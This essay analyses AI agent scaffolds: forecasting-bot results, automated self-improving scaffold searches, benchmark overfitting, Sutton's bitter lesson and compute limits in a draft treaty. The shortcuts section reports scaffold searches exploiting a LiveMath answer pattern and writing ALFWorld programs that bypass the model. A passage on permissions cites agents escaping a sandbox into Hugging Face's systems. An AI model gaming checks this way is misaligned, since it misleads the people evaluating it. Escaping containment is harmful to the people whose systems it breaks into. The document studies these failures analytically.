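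Metaculus's own bots give some indication of how much of this progress came from scaffolds. They run different models in nearly the same simple scaffold, which searches the news, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combines the answers. The best of them placed 2nd of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus takes this decline as a sign that other people's scaffolds are improving. But the last two places are both at about the top 10% of the field, so all of the relative decline came before the end of 2025.

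The bot that came 2nd used OpenAI's o3. In spring 2026, o3 in the same scaffold was no longer in the top 20. Newer models did little better in that scaffold. Among Metaculus's own bots, o3 scored 8.5, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort scored 8.6, and GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first with 11.3, all with margins of error of 3 to 4 points. If newer models gained so little in the simple scaffold, better scaffolds probably explain part of how other bots overtook o3. They can't explain all of it, because nine of the ten best outside bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than any of Metaculus's top bots used.

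Reasoning effort made a clearer difference. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher effort, and all eight scored better at higher effort. GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 at standard effort, less than half its score at high effort. Anyone with a fixed model could raise the effort setting immediately, but couldn't repeat the gain after reaching the maximum.

A Metaculus survey of bot makers compared 33 features of their bots with the bots' scores. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34) and collecting text from web pages (0.33). Having the model criticise its own forecast had a correlation of −0.07, in line with how little the strong models in *Harness-Zero* gained from reviewing without notes. The performance analysis covered only about 40 bots, and none of these correlations is statistically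 significant after correcting for the number of features tested. If the link with prediction markets is real, it also shows a scaffold using people's judgment, since a market price reflects what traders believe.

After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffold choices matter much more when everyone uses frontier models. This is nearly true by definition, because if all the bots have equally good models, any remaining differences in their results, however small, must come from something else.

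Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12, far below the top ten. A scaffold that combines forecasts therefore needs a way to choose which forecasters to include. Metaculus chose its team by the bots' scores on other questions, which was possible because those questions had already been resolved. A company choosing between research plans may wait years to learn whether even one of them was right.

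## Whether scaffolds that improve themselves keep improving

An engineer can test a change to a scaffold within hours by scoring the new version on a set of tasks, while a research plan takes much longer to judge. An AI agent can therefore take over the rewriting and repeat it many times. If each rewrite made the next improvement easier to find, a model could keep getting more useful without further training.

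Most automated scaffold searches follow the same steps, which Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write out as an algorithm:

1. Run the current scaffold on a set of search tasks, and save its code, its scores and the full record of each attempt.
2. Give these files to an improver, usually a coding agent, which looks for the causes of failures.
3. Have the improver write one or more new versions.
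4. Run each working version on the same tasks and save the results.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best version.

The model that attempts the tasks, the solver, keeps the same weights throughout. The improver can run on that model or on a stronger one. A careful experimenter tests the winning scaffold on tasks held out from the search.

### Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine

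*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduced the search system that Kim and colleagues later used for their coverage tests. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. The improver is Claude Code with Opus 4.6. On text classification, the best scaffold it found scored 56.7% on the search tasks, compared with 41.3% when the improver could see only code and scores, not the records of the attempts.

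On held-out classification tasks, the winning scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. In mathematics, a 40-round search found a way of looking up solved problems that raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points, though ordinary keyword search alone raised it by 3.4. On Terminal-Bench 2, the scaffold found by the search scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built scaffold the search started from. That lead is small, and the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks.

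Progress was uneven in a ten-round run on Terminal-Bench 2. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%, and the first two rewrites scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The improver traced the drop to new cleanup instructions in both, which had led the agent to delete files it still needed. Removing those instructions raised the score to 63.3%, but the next three rewrites also scored below the original. In round seven, the improver only added one command that lists the installed languages and tools before the agent's first step. That became the best version so far, because agents had been spending several steps finding this information.

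*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same agent as both improver and solver. The agent edits its own code, so a change that makes it better at programming may also make it better at the next edit. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system keeps every version that can still edit code, and tends to build on those with high scores and few descendants. A mediocre version with one useful feature can therefore still lead to better versions.

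Over 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent had only a shell and a file editor, so much of the gain may have come from adding features that other scaffolds already had, such as better editing tools and management of long histories. But the system also beat a control in which the original agent did all the rewriting, which suggests that it helped to improve the agent that does the rewriting.

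The agent could not change the rules for keeping and choosing versions, but later systems have changed or loosened them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, guides its search by how promising a whole family of versions is. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the agent rewrite the improvement procedure itself.

### Search against plain retrying

Each round of a search for a better scaffold runs the tasks again, and the same compute could instead be used for more attempts with the old scaffold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, criticised earlier studies for not comparing these two uses and for searching and testing on the same tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of 2.0. Each method had a budget of five attempts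 per task and started with a scaffold that offered only a shell. The same model solved the tasks and improved the scaffold.

This table gives the average score of the three models, with and without access to the benchmark's own tests:

| Method | Use of the five attempts | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | One attempt only | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
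| Sequential refinement | Each attempt builds on a summary of the one before | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Shared scaffold search | Five versions of one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Scaffold search per task | A separate scaffold, rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Without the tests, shared search did slightly worse than a single attempt, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%. The improver had only its own reading of the attempts to judge by, so it could not reliably distinguish helpful rewrites from harmful ones.

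The gap between 69.7% for shared search and 82.0% for parallel sampling overstates the weakness of search. The 69.7% is the score of single attempts with the chosen scaffold, whereas the 82.0% is coverage over five attempts, because the tests pick the final answer. If the tests can also pick among five attempts for shared search, it solves 79.0%, which is still less than parallel sampling and less than the 87.1% that sequential refinement reaches on the same measure.

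A better scaffold might still be worth more than five attempts, because a company pays for the search once and can use the result on every later task. To test whether improvements carry over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search, though with so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points.

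### Rewriting the scaffold during a long task

On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, the same researchers got a very different result. They let the agent rewrite its memory, skills, tools and automatic checks while it played. Across 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, up from 43.3 under sequential refinement with a fixed scaffold and the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, up from 21.1. Both gains are about 80%.

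When the agents could rewrite only their memory, they scored 59.3 and 25.9, so the other parts of the scaffold mattered too. The agents wrote small programs for exploring the games, such as one that compares two frames. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. In 12-hour runs on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, rewriting the scaffold raised scores by 11% on average.

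To explain why search helped here but not on Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues suggest that a shell is enough for most of the terminal tasks these models can solve, so the models themselves may cause the remaining failures. The games leave more room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback during play. Timing probably matters too, because a terminal task ends once the agent solves it, whereas a tool written on the first level of a game can help on every later level. The tool can therefore be worth writing even if it is useless in the next game.

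The experiment didn't test whether one game's scaffold helps with another, and it didn't compare the search with parallel sampling. A better model may also have helped more than the search did. The agents started from VISTA, a hand-built scaffold, with its memory features switched off. With those features on, VISTA scores 59.3 using Opus 4.8 and reportedly a perfect 100 using the newer Opus 5, though the conditions may have differed.

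Rewriting a scaffold for one task may help with open-ended work too. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, had Claude models carry out 30 machine-learning research projects derived from job advertisements. The scaffold was prompt text that set out roles for several agents, what they should tell each other and the order in which they should work. After each attempt, a judge model compared the result with the previous one, and an improver revised the text using the history of these verdicts. The search stops when too few projects improve from one round to the next.

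After two revisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort beat the same model at maximum effort on 20 of the 30 projects. Opus 4.7 needed one revision to beat its higher effort settings, and Opus 4.8 needed two. But two revisions take three full attempts at each project, and the result was compared with a single attempt at higher effort. A comparison with the best of three ordinary attempts would have been fairer. The judges were also models, and clear presentation was one of their criteria, so a win may partly reflect better presentation.

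### Shortcuts and extra compute

A search can raise a score without making the scaffold better at the work. Ding and colleagues divide each gain into three parts:

gain = overfitting + extra compute + remainder.

To measure how much of the gain came from extra compute, the researchers gave the original scaffold as much compute as the new one used. To measure overfitting, they removed any shortcuts they could find from the new scaffold and checked how far its score fell. The gain left after subtracting both effects is an upper limit on general improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts.

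They applied this method to three search systems and 11 solvers. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra compute for 14%. That leaves at most about a third for general improvement.

On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option stating that one of the other options was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this option appeared, it was the right answer, and all three search systems found this pattern. The held-out questions had the same flaw. One small model with an evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Its overall held-out score alone would have looked like progress in mathematics.

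On ALFWorld, the set of simulated household chores, some searches produced an ordinary program that solved every task used in the search without calling the model. It relied on the benchmark's fixed phrasing and on a list of where each object is usually found. Such a program might suit someone whose tasks never changed, but small changes in wording could break it.

On SWE-bench Verified, Meta-Harness raised the search scores of four solvers by 8 to 33 points. Ding and colleagues found overfitting in only one of the four scaffolds. But two of the other three did worse than the original scaffold on held-out tasks, even though the method had attributed none of their gain to overfitting.

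The settings closest to a fixed frontier model are those in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve its own scaffold. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified and 48.6 points on LiveMath, all from the shortcut. On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of creative answers, extra compute explained 75% of the gain.

The usual safeguard against overfitting is to choose the final scaffold by its score on separate validation tasks. Doing this improved the held-out score in 10 of 16 settings and lowered it in the other six.

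### Whether a better improver finds more

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on held-out tasks. The study kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver and compared nine models as improvers, each with up to 20 rounds. The starting scaffold scored 29.7 on 448 held-out tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised this by 16.6 points to 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a set of human-built scaffolds for the same kinds of work.

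Most of that gain came from adding an obvious missing tool. The starting scaffold had a shell but no web search, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a search tool. The score on questions that require searching rose from 11.7 to 44.5, while the score on office work rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks where the scaffold affects the score, so ordinary work would probably show smaller gains. The improved scaffold still scored slightly higher than the hand-built one on general agent tasks, with 59.4 against 56.3.

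An improver doesn't have to be stronger than the solver, so a fixed frontier model could improve its own scaffold. When GLM-5.2 was both improver and solver, its score rose from 38.0 to 48.4.

If better improvers produce better scaffolds, an agent that improves its own improver could make progress faster over time. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested seven models as improvers on three benchmarks. The average gains from the best and worst improvers never differed by more than 3.1 points. On SkillsBench, which tests agents on procedures from many fields, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. For one data-processing task, the two models wrote skill files with the same sequence of steps, and the agent solving the task succeeded with either file.

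The model solving the tasks mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the middling Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from an improved scaffold, while Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 and the weak Qwen3-32B gained 4.4. The weak model often didn't open the skill files or stopped following them partway through. Opus followed them well but was already solving most of the tasks it could.

If replacing a small model with a frontier one barely improves the rewrites, a better scaffold around the improver probably won't improve them much either. But Lin and colleagues let their improvers edit only skill files and, on one benchmark, prompts and memory. In Evo-Bench, where improvers could rewrite all the code, the gains ranged from 6.2 to 16.6 points, and a frontier model came first. Better improvers may therefore help when they can make substantial changes to the scaffold. *Harness^2* tries to build a better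 improver by feeding the lessons from each task into the improver's own scaffold, without telling it whether its answers were right.

### Two models of growth

Suppose a scaffold starts with a score of 42 and the fixed model's ceiling is 70. In a simple model of diminishing returns, each round closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the score after n rounds is

70 − 28 × 0.7^n.

The first round adds 8.4 points and the fifth adds 2.0, which brings the score to about 65.

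In a model of compounding, each round also improves the improver. Suppose the first round adds only 2 points but every later round adds 30% more than the one before. The score is then

42 + 2 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3.

| Model | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 42 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Compounding | 42 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 77.2 |

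The compounding search is behind for the first five rounds and then passes the other search's ceiling. Its growth can't last long on one benchmark, since no score can exceed 100, but the same growth might appear on harder tasks. If the ceiling stays at 70, a better improver only reaches it sooner. For growth to continue, new versions have to make new tasks solvable, and the coverage results from Kim and colleagues suggest that most scaffold gains don't come from this.

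Most published curves look more like diminishing returns. In text classification, Meta-Harness matched the best results of two rival methods within its first four versions, and the other 36 added about 11 points. Huang and colleagues report that improvers often found good designs early and then made harmful changes. Most of their runs ended before round 20 because the improver proposed invalid code or got stuck in a loop. With budgets of 10, 15 and 20 rounds, GLM-5.2 improved quickly up to 15 and then levelled off, while Qwen3.7-Max improved steadily. That steady rise is the best sign that the gains from search had not run out, but it comes from single runs and shows no acceleration.

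The score curve of a self-improving scaffold can flatten even when the search for better versions isn't near a ceiling. These curves usually show the best score so far, which becomes harder to beat as the search goes on, even if new versions are as good on average as earlier ones. Luck adds to the flattening, because a version that scores unusually well by chance sets a record that a slightly better version may not beat.

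The curves are also very short. The research-project scaffolds went through one to four revisions, and Wang and colleagues allowed five versions on Terminal-Bench. *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness on four benchmarks, where the searches ran out of budget after 4 to 11 rounds. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) stopped after three rounds and also trained the solver in each round, so the solver's weights were not fixed.

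Slow compounding would be very hard to detect in runs of this length. If each round made the improver 3% better, the gain per round would take about 23 rounds to double. Only the 40-round mathematics search and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran longer than that. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained less than 0.4 points a round on SWE-bench Verified, and much of that may have been catching up with other scaffolds.

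## The bitter lesson and the scaffolds that better models replaced

Self-improving scaffolds have had little time to compound their gains. Hand-built scaffolds rarely get much more time, because developers discard them when a better model arrives. Boris Cherny had this in mind when he said that the bitter lesson always wins. The phrase "the bitter lesson" comes from a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton.

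### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and describes a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. A rival approach that relies on more computation overtakes it.

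He gives four main cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge that was meant to avoid search | Search, plus learning from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models in the 1970s, and later deep learning |
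| Vision | Programs that looked for edges and other chosen features | Neural networks that learn from examples |

The winning methods used search, which tries many possibilities, or learning, which adjusts a program to fit data. Both can use almost any amount of computation. A faster computer runs a hand-written rule for finding edges more quickly but doesn't change its answer.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were constant, which would make human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. The amount is nearly constant during one project but grows greatly over a career. He also thinks that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use, so the early gains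 make later ones harder to achieve.

Sutton argues from historical cases that he picked knowing how they had turned out. His essay also gives no rule for how long methods built on human knowledge will outperform general methods that use more computation. In Go, search took about 20 years longer to win than in chess. An engineer who needs a working product this year may be right to write the rules by hand, since Sutton grants that they always help at first.

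### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people were still doing the design work, but in different places. Image-labeling networks, for example, have a front end that people designed to recognize an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this too would take many times more computation. People also choose the network's architecture, label its training data and design chips to run it. He concludes that we should compare everything each approach requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

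Sutton's own cases support part of this. The 1997 chess program ran on special hardware, and he acknowledges that vision networks still have some structure built in. But a network design or a chip can be used for thousands of tasks, while a rule about chess openings is useful for only one. If 1,000 person-years of design work support 10,000 applications, each application's share is about five weeks. Moving human work from single tasks to general methods therefore greatly reduces the work needed per task.

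Brooks also predicted that relying on ever more computation would be unsustainable, partly because chips were improving more slowly. He was right that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, but those companies kept paying for them, and the models kept improving.

His point about total cost helps explain why developers abandon scaffolds so readily. A lab spreads the cost of training a new model over all its customers, but a company that builds on the model pays for its own engineers. Waiting for the next release can therefore look almost free compared with six months of scaffold work.

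### A scaffold with very few rules

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, argues that the bitter lesson now applies to scaffolds. Most scaffolds fix many decisions before the model sees the task. The prompt prescribes a way of working, the tools and time limits restrict how the model can act, and a token threshold triggers compaction. According to the paper, these settings help weaker models but hold back the strongest ones.

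Their scaffold, Freehand, gives the model a shell, a memory and a meter. The model sets its own time limit for each command, edits its own context and can check how much it has used so far. The prompt is about 200 words long and prescribes no workflow. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI*, puts Freehand's fixed text at about 350 tokens, with one tool. Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens and 23 tools, and Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools. (Liu and Han's count for Claude Code was about twice as high, perhaps because they used another version or counted tool descriptions differently.)

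Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with each vendor's own scaffold, using three families of frontier models in five domains. Freehand scored higher in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average, at 49% lower cost. In a controlled rerun, the other scaffolds took 17% to 62% longer. Freehand also beat a scaffold that offered only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, which suggests that these restrictions explain part of the gap. With weaker models, the vendors' scaffolds did better than Freehand.

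That reversal is the best evidence here for Sutton's third step, because the same built-in rules appear to help one model and hinder another. The gap is much larger than the one Liu and Han found between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but they tested only bug fixing.

But Freehand is itself a scaffold, so its 5.1 points count as a scaffolding gain for a fixed model. The gain is evidence against elaborate scaffolds, but it also shows that popular scaffolds had not reached the limit of what their models could do. Removing harmful rules can add only a little more, because an engineer can remove each rule only once and a 200-word prompt leaves little to cut.

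In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tried a small version of the comparison with two scaffolds of their own, one minimal and one prescriptive. They ran eight tasks with each scaffold, twice with Claude Haiku 5.5 and twice with Claude Opus 5.5. Both scaffolds passed every run of the seven ordinary tasks, and the minimal one was 13% to 17% cheaper. The eighth task was to build a program, which takes 35 seconds. The prescriptive scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds and passed only one of its four runs, while the minimal one let the model choose a longer limit and passed all four. Haiku, the smaller model, also did better with the minimal scaffold, but the tasks were probably too easy to show whether it needed the extra help of the prescriptive one.

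A 60-second limit would also have fixed that build, but any fixed limit will be wrong for some command. Letting the model choose the limit helps only if it does choose one, and models did not always do so in the Pi scaffold that Li and colleagues tested.

### What developers removed

Vercel, a web hosting company, has an internal agent called d0 that answers staff questions by querying company data. Its engineers reported better accuracy after they removed almost all of its tools. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), the old version had 18 specialised tools and a heavily engineered prompt, while the new one had a single tool for running shell commands. With Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the agent was 3.5 times as fast and used 37% fewer tokens. Those success rates are possible on a test with as few as five questions,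 so the gain in accuracy may be one extra right answer.

PromptLayer quotes Andrew Qu, the engineer behind the change, as saying that it reiterated the bitter lesson. If so, the extra computation went into training the model, since the new agent uses less when it runs. Brooks's objection also applies here, because the agent still depends on a "semantic layer", files in which people have defined what the company's data means. Vercel's *OSS Data Analyst*, an agent with a similar design, searches such files with ordinary commands and then writes its query. The new agent looks up knowledge of the data that engineers used to build into tools and prompts. A company without such definitions would probably gain much less from deleting its tools.

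Manus, a startup with a general-purpose agent, has rebuilt its scaffold even more often. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) explains that the company chose to build on other companies' models because of an earlier failure. Ji's previous startup had trained its own models to extract information from text, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant overnight. Better general models can therefore replace small, specially trained models as well as hand-written scaffolds.

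By July 2025 Manus had rebuilt its scaffold four times. Ji recommended that an agent keep rewriting a to-do list so that its goals stay near the end of the context. By December, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), a follow-up by another writer, Manus's biggest gains of the previous six months had come from removing parts of the scaffold. It had dropped the to-do list because rewriting it had used about 30% of the tokens, replaced complex tools with a shell, and removed the agents that managed other agents.

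The history is less clear than the follow-up's account, which presents this as the bitter lesson at work. Ji wrote that each of the first four rebuilds came after the team had found a better way to shape the context, and did not mention new models as the reason. The team replaced the to-do list with a planning sub-agent, which is also scaffolding. Some of these rewrites look like ordinary engineering progress, which could continue even if the model stayed the same. Models also improved during those months, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the removals alone.

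Anthropic's context resets are a cleaner case. Sonnet 4.5 needed these fresh sessions, but when Anthropic tried the same scaffold with Opus 4.5, it found that the resets had become "dead weight".

Removing other parts was harder. When the engineer behind Anthropic's three-agent scaffold first tried to simplify it, he cut too much at once, couldn't match the original's performance and couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. He kept the planner because without it the builder started coding immediately and produced a program with fewer features. He also added instructions on how to build AI agents into an app, a subject too recent for the model's training data to cover well. In Anthropic's account, he concluded that better models change which work on scaffolds is useful but don't reduce the amount of it.

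Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session, has also become shorter. It went from 188 lines to 169 when version 2.0 came out with Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of the prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This shows that the newest models don't need those instructions for such tasks. But some of the text may never have helped, so Anthropic would also have to report how older models do without it to show that better models had made it redundant.

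### How training absorbs a scaffold

An instruction works by changing which outputs are likely, and training can make the same change permanent. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model outputs y when it gets task x, and p(y | h, x) the probability when the scaffold adds an instruction h. A developer can collect outputs that the old model produced with the instruction, delete the instruction from the records, and train a new model on them until

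p_new(y | x) ≈ p_old(y | h, x).

The new model then behaves roughly as if it had read the instruction. Researchers call this technique context distillation.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect even if nobody writes the instruction. Suppose a coding agent tests its program before finishing in 60% of attempts, or in 95% when prompted to. Attempts that include testing succeed more often, so training that rewards success makes testing more common. If the next model tests its program in 97% of attempts without the instruction, including it only adds tokens to the prompt.

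*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes the past few years as a cycle in which models absorb parts of the scaffold and engineers delete them. In October 2022, the ReAct loop existed only as a prompting method. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early agents from spring 2023, gave models a loop and full autonomy, but the models were too unreliable to use the loop. Claude Code succeeded in 2025 with a similar loop, still in the scaffold, after training had given models the skill to use it more reliably.

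Outsiders can rarely confirm that a particular instruction has been trained into a model. The comparison of Claude Code's prompts suggests that some quick fixes had been "folded into the model", but that is an inference from their disappearance from the prompts.

Training also explains why a plain shell can replace so many tools. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* points out that models have learned from huge amounts of code, including code that searches folders and files. A tool that Vercel invented last month isn't in that training data, so the model has to learn it from a description in the prompt.

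Better training can also make part of a scaffold more useful. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results for compaction on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction the scaffold allowed. Extra compaction did help Opus 4.5, which reached 68% with the same setup, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models are also better in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. In another test, letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter its tools' output before reading it raised its score from 45.3% to 61.6%. In both cases, the scaffold provides a general facility and the model decides what to keep.

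### Which parts a better model replaces

These cases suggest a rough ranking of scaffold parts, from the most exposed to the least:

| Part | What it supplies | What a better model does to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs for one model's habits | A way around a specific fault | Can make it useless in a single release | Context resets |
| Workflow rules and hints | Someone's idea of how to do the work | Usually replaces it | Most of Claude Code's old prompt |
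| Specialised tools for what a shell can do | A shortcut for a weaker model | Usually replaces it | Most of d0's 18 tools |
| Context management | Room for a long history | Takes over the decisions but still needs the mechanism | Compaction |
| Sampling and search | More computation per task | Absorbs some of it | Repeated attempts with a verifier |
| Data access and basic tools | Current facts and the power to act | Still needs them | d0's data files and database |
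| Permissions | Limits on what an agent may do | May make them more important | Passwords kept out of the agent's reach |

Sampling and search fit Sutton's lesson because they get better results from more computation. But the lesson doesn't require that computation to happen in the scaffold. Reasoning models now do in one call much of what once took many calls to GPT-4o. Running such a model ten times and testing the answers can still help, so a better model replaces only some of the search.

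Automated scaffold search is also search in Sutton's sense, since he wanted programs to make discoveries themselves instead of having ours built in. Its findings may still be short-lived. The prompt-selection rule that Meta-Harness found for gpt-oss-20b failed on other benchmarks, as a handwritten rule might have. But the search can run again when the model or the task changes, usually at a lower cost than a team of engineers.

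Even better models need access to data and tools, because a model's weights don't contain this morning's sales figures and an agent can't change a file without a tool. But the form of that access can become obsolete. Vercel, for example, deleted its specialised tools and kept read-only access to the database.

Permissions may matter more as models improve. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argues that capabilities move into the model while limits on its actions have to stay outside it. He cites an incident in July 2026, when agents that a frontier lab was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stores passwords and access tokens where the agent's code can't reach them. Giving the agent a token with limited powers would be simpler, but it would mean guessing what Claude can't do with one.

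Models are taking over even some permission decisions. Claude Code has a mode in which a second Claude checks whether each command is safe. Anthropic recommends it only where users trust the general direction of the work, and still considers dedicated tools useful for some high-stakes actions. Better permissions mostly prevent harm and don't help an agent solve more tasks, so their durability is weak evidence of how far a fixed model's scores could rise.

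Better models are more likely to stop needing hints about how to work than instructions about what someone wants. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, expects clear instructions to remain a problem however good AI gets, because people already struggle to explain what they want to capable colleagues. A better model may not need a reminder to test its code, but it still can't know that a customer wants invoices in Portuguese unless someone has told it or put the fact where it can look.

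## Whether the bitter lesson weakens when frontier models stop improving

Hand-built scaffolds might last much longer if no better model replaced them, and Sutton's essay seems to allow for this. He writes that if the computation available to an AI system were constant, human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance".

Computation could keep growing even if frontier training stopped, because companies could buy more chips to run existing models, fine-tune them, or train smaller ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, made a similar point about laws that target models by the size of their training runs, since companies can also make models more capable by using more computation for reasoning.

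### What a treaty might restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a halt in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Their limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out:

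| Activity | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Need approval, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | Need no approval |
| Running existing models | Allowed, but inspectors may limit the speed of chips |
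| Research on better general training methods or more efficient AI chips | Restricted |
| Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed |

The draft treaty is less clear about scaffolds. Its definition of frontier methods excludes methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. But its commentary says the research ban would have to cover work that makes AI systems more capable, including better algorithms for inference. An engineer could probably keep improving a scaffold for reading X-rays, but might need permission to improve a general-purpose one. The treaty would then favour building knowledge of a single subject into a system by hand, an approach Sutton expects to lose to general methods.

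### Cheaper inference for the same model

Suppose frontier training stops but chips keep getting cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a budget that pays for 10 attempts at a task today will pay for 320 in ten years. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would then go from a 10% chance of solving the task at least once to a 96% chance, with no change to its weights.

This is still Sutton's pattern, but now inside the scaffold. A hand-written hint that saves a few attempts loses value as attempts get cheaper, while sampling and automated scaffold search can use all the extra computation. A good verifier, even a hand-written one, becomes more valuable because it has more attempts to choose from. Sutton accepts that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, though he thinks they usually do in practice.

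*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives examples of extra inference making up for less training. A model with 4 billion weights matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model, with a new way of scaling inference. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

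Extra inference reportedly helps only within limits. It did little for earlier models until reinforcement learning trained models to use it better. If frontier models stopped improving, their earlier training would therefore determine how much they could gain from the extra inference that cheaper chips allow.

### A cap on inference as well

Sutton's condition comes closest to holding if the computation for running models is also fixed. Suppose a company can use a million tokens a day, each attempt at a task takes 10,000 tokens, and half the attempts succeed. The company then completes 50 tasks a day. An engineer who halves the tokens per attempt raises that to 100 tasks, which would otherwise take twice as many chips.

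Automated search uses tokens that could otherwise go to the company's tasks. If a search uses 20 million tokens, the company loses 20 days of output. A scaffold that completes 10% more tasks per token makes up for this after 200 days. Plain retrying beat shared scaffold search on Terminal-Bench at the same budget, so a company might do better to have people think of improvements and save its tokens for testing them.

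The draft treaty would not go this far. Its limits on chip speed are meant to help inspectors tell inference from training, and factories could keep making existing designs. Total computation for inference could therefore keep growing, though the ban on research into more efficient chips would slow the fall in its price.

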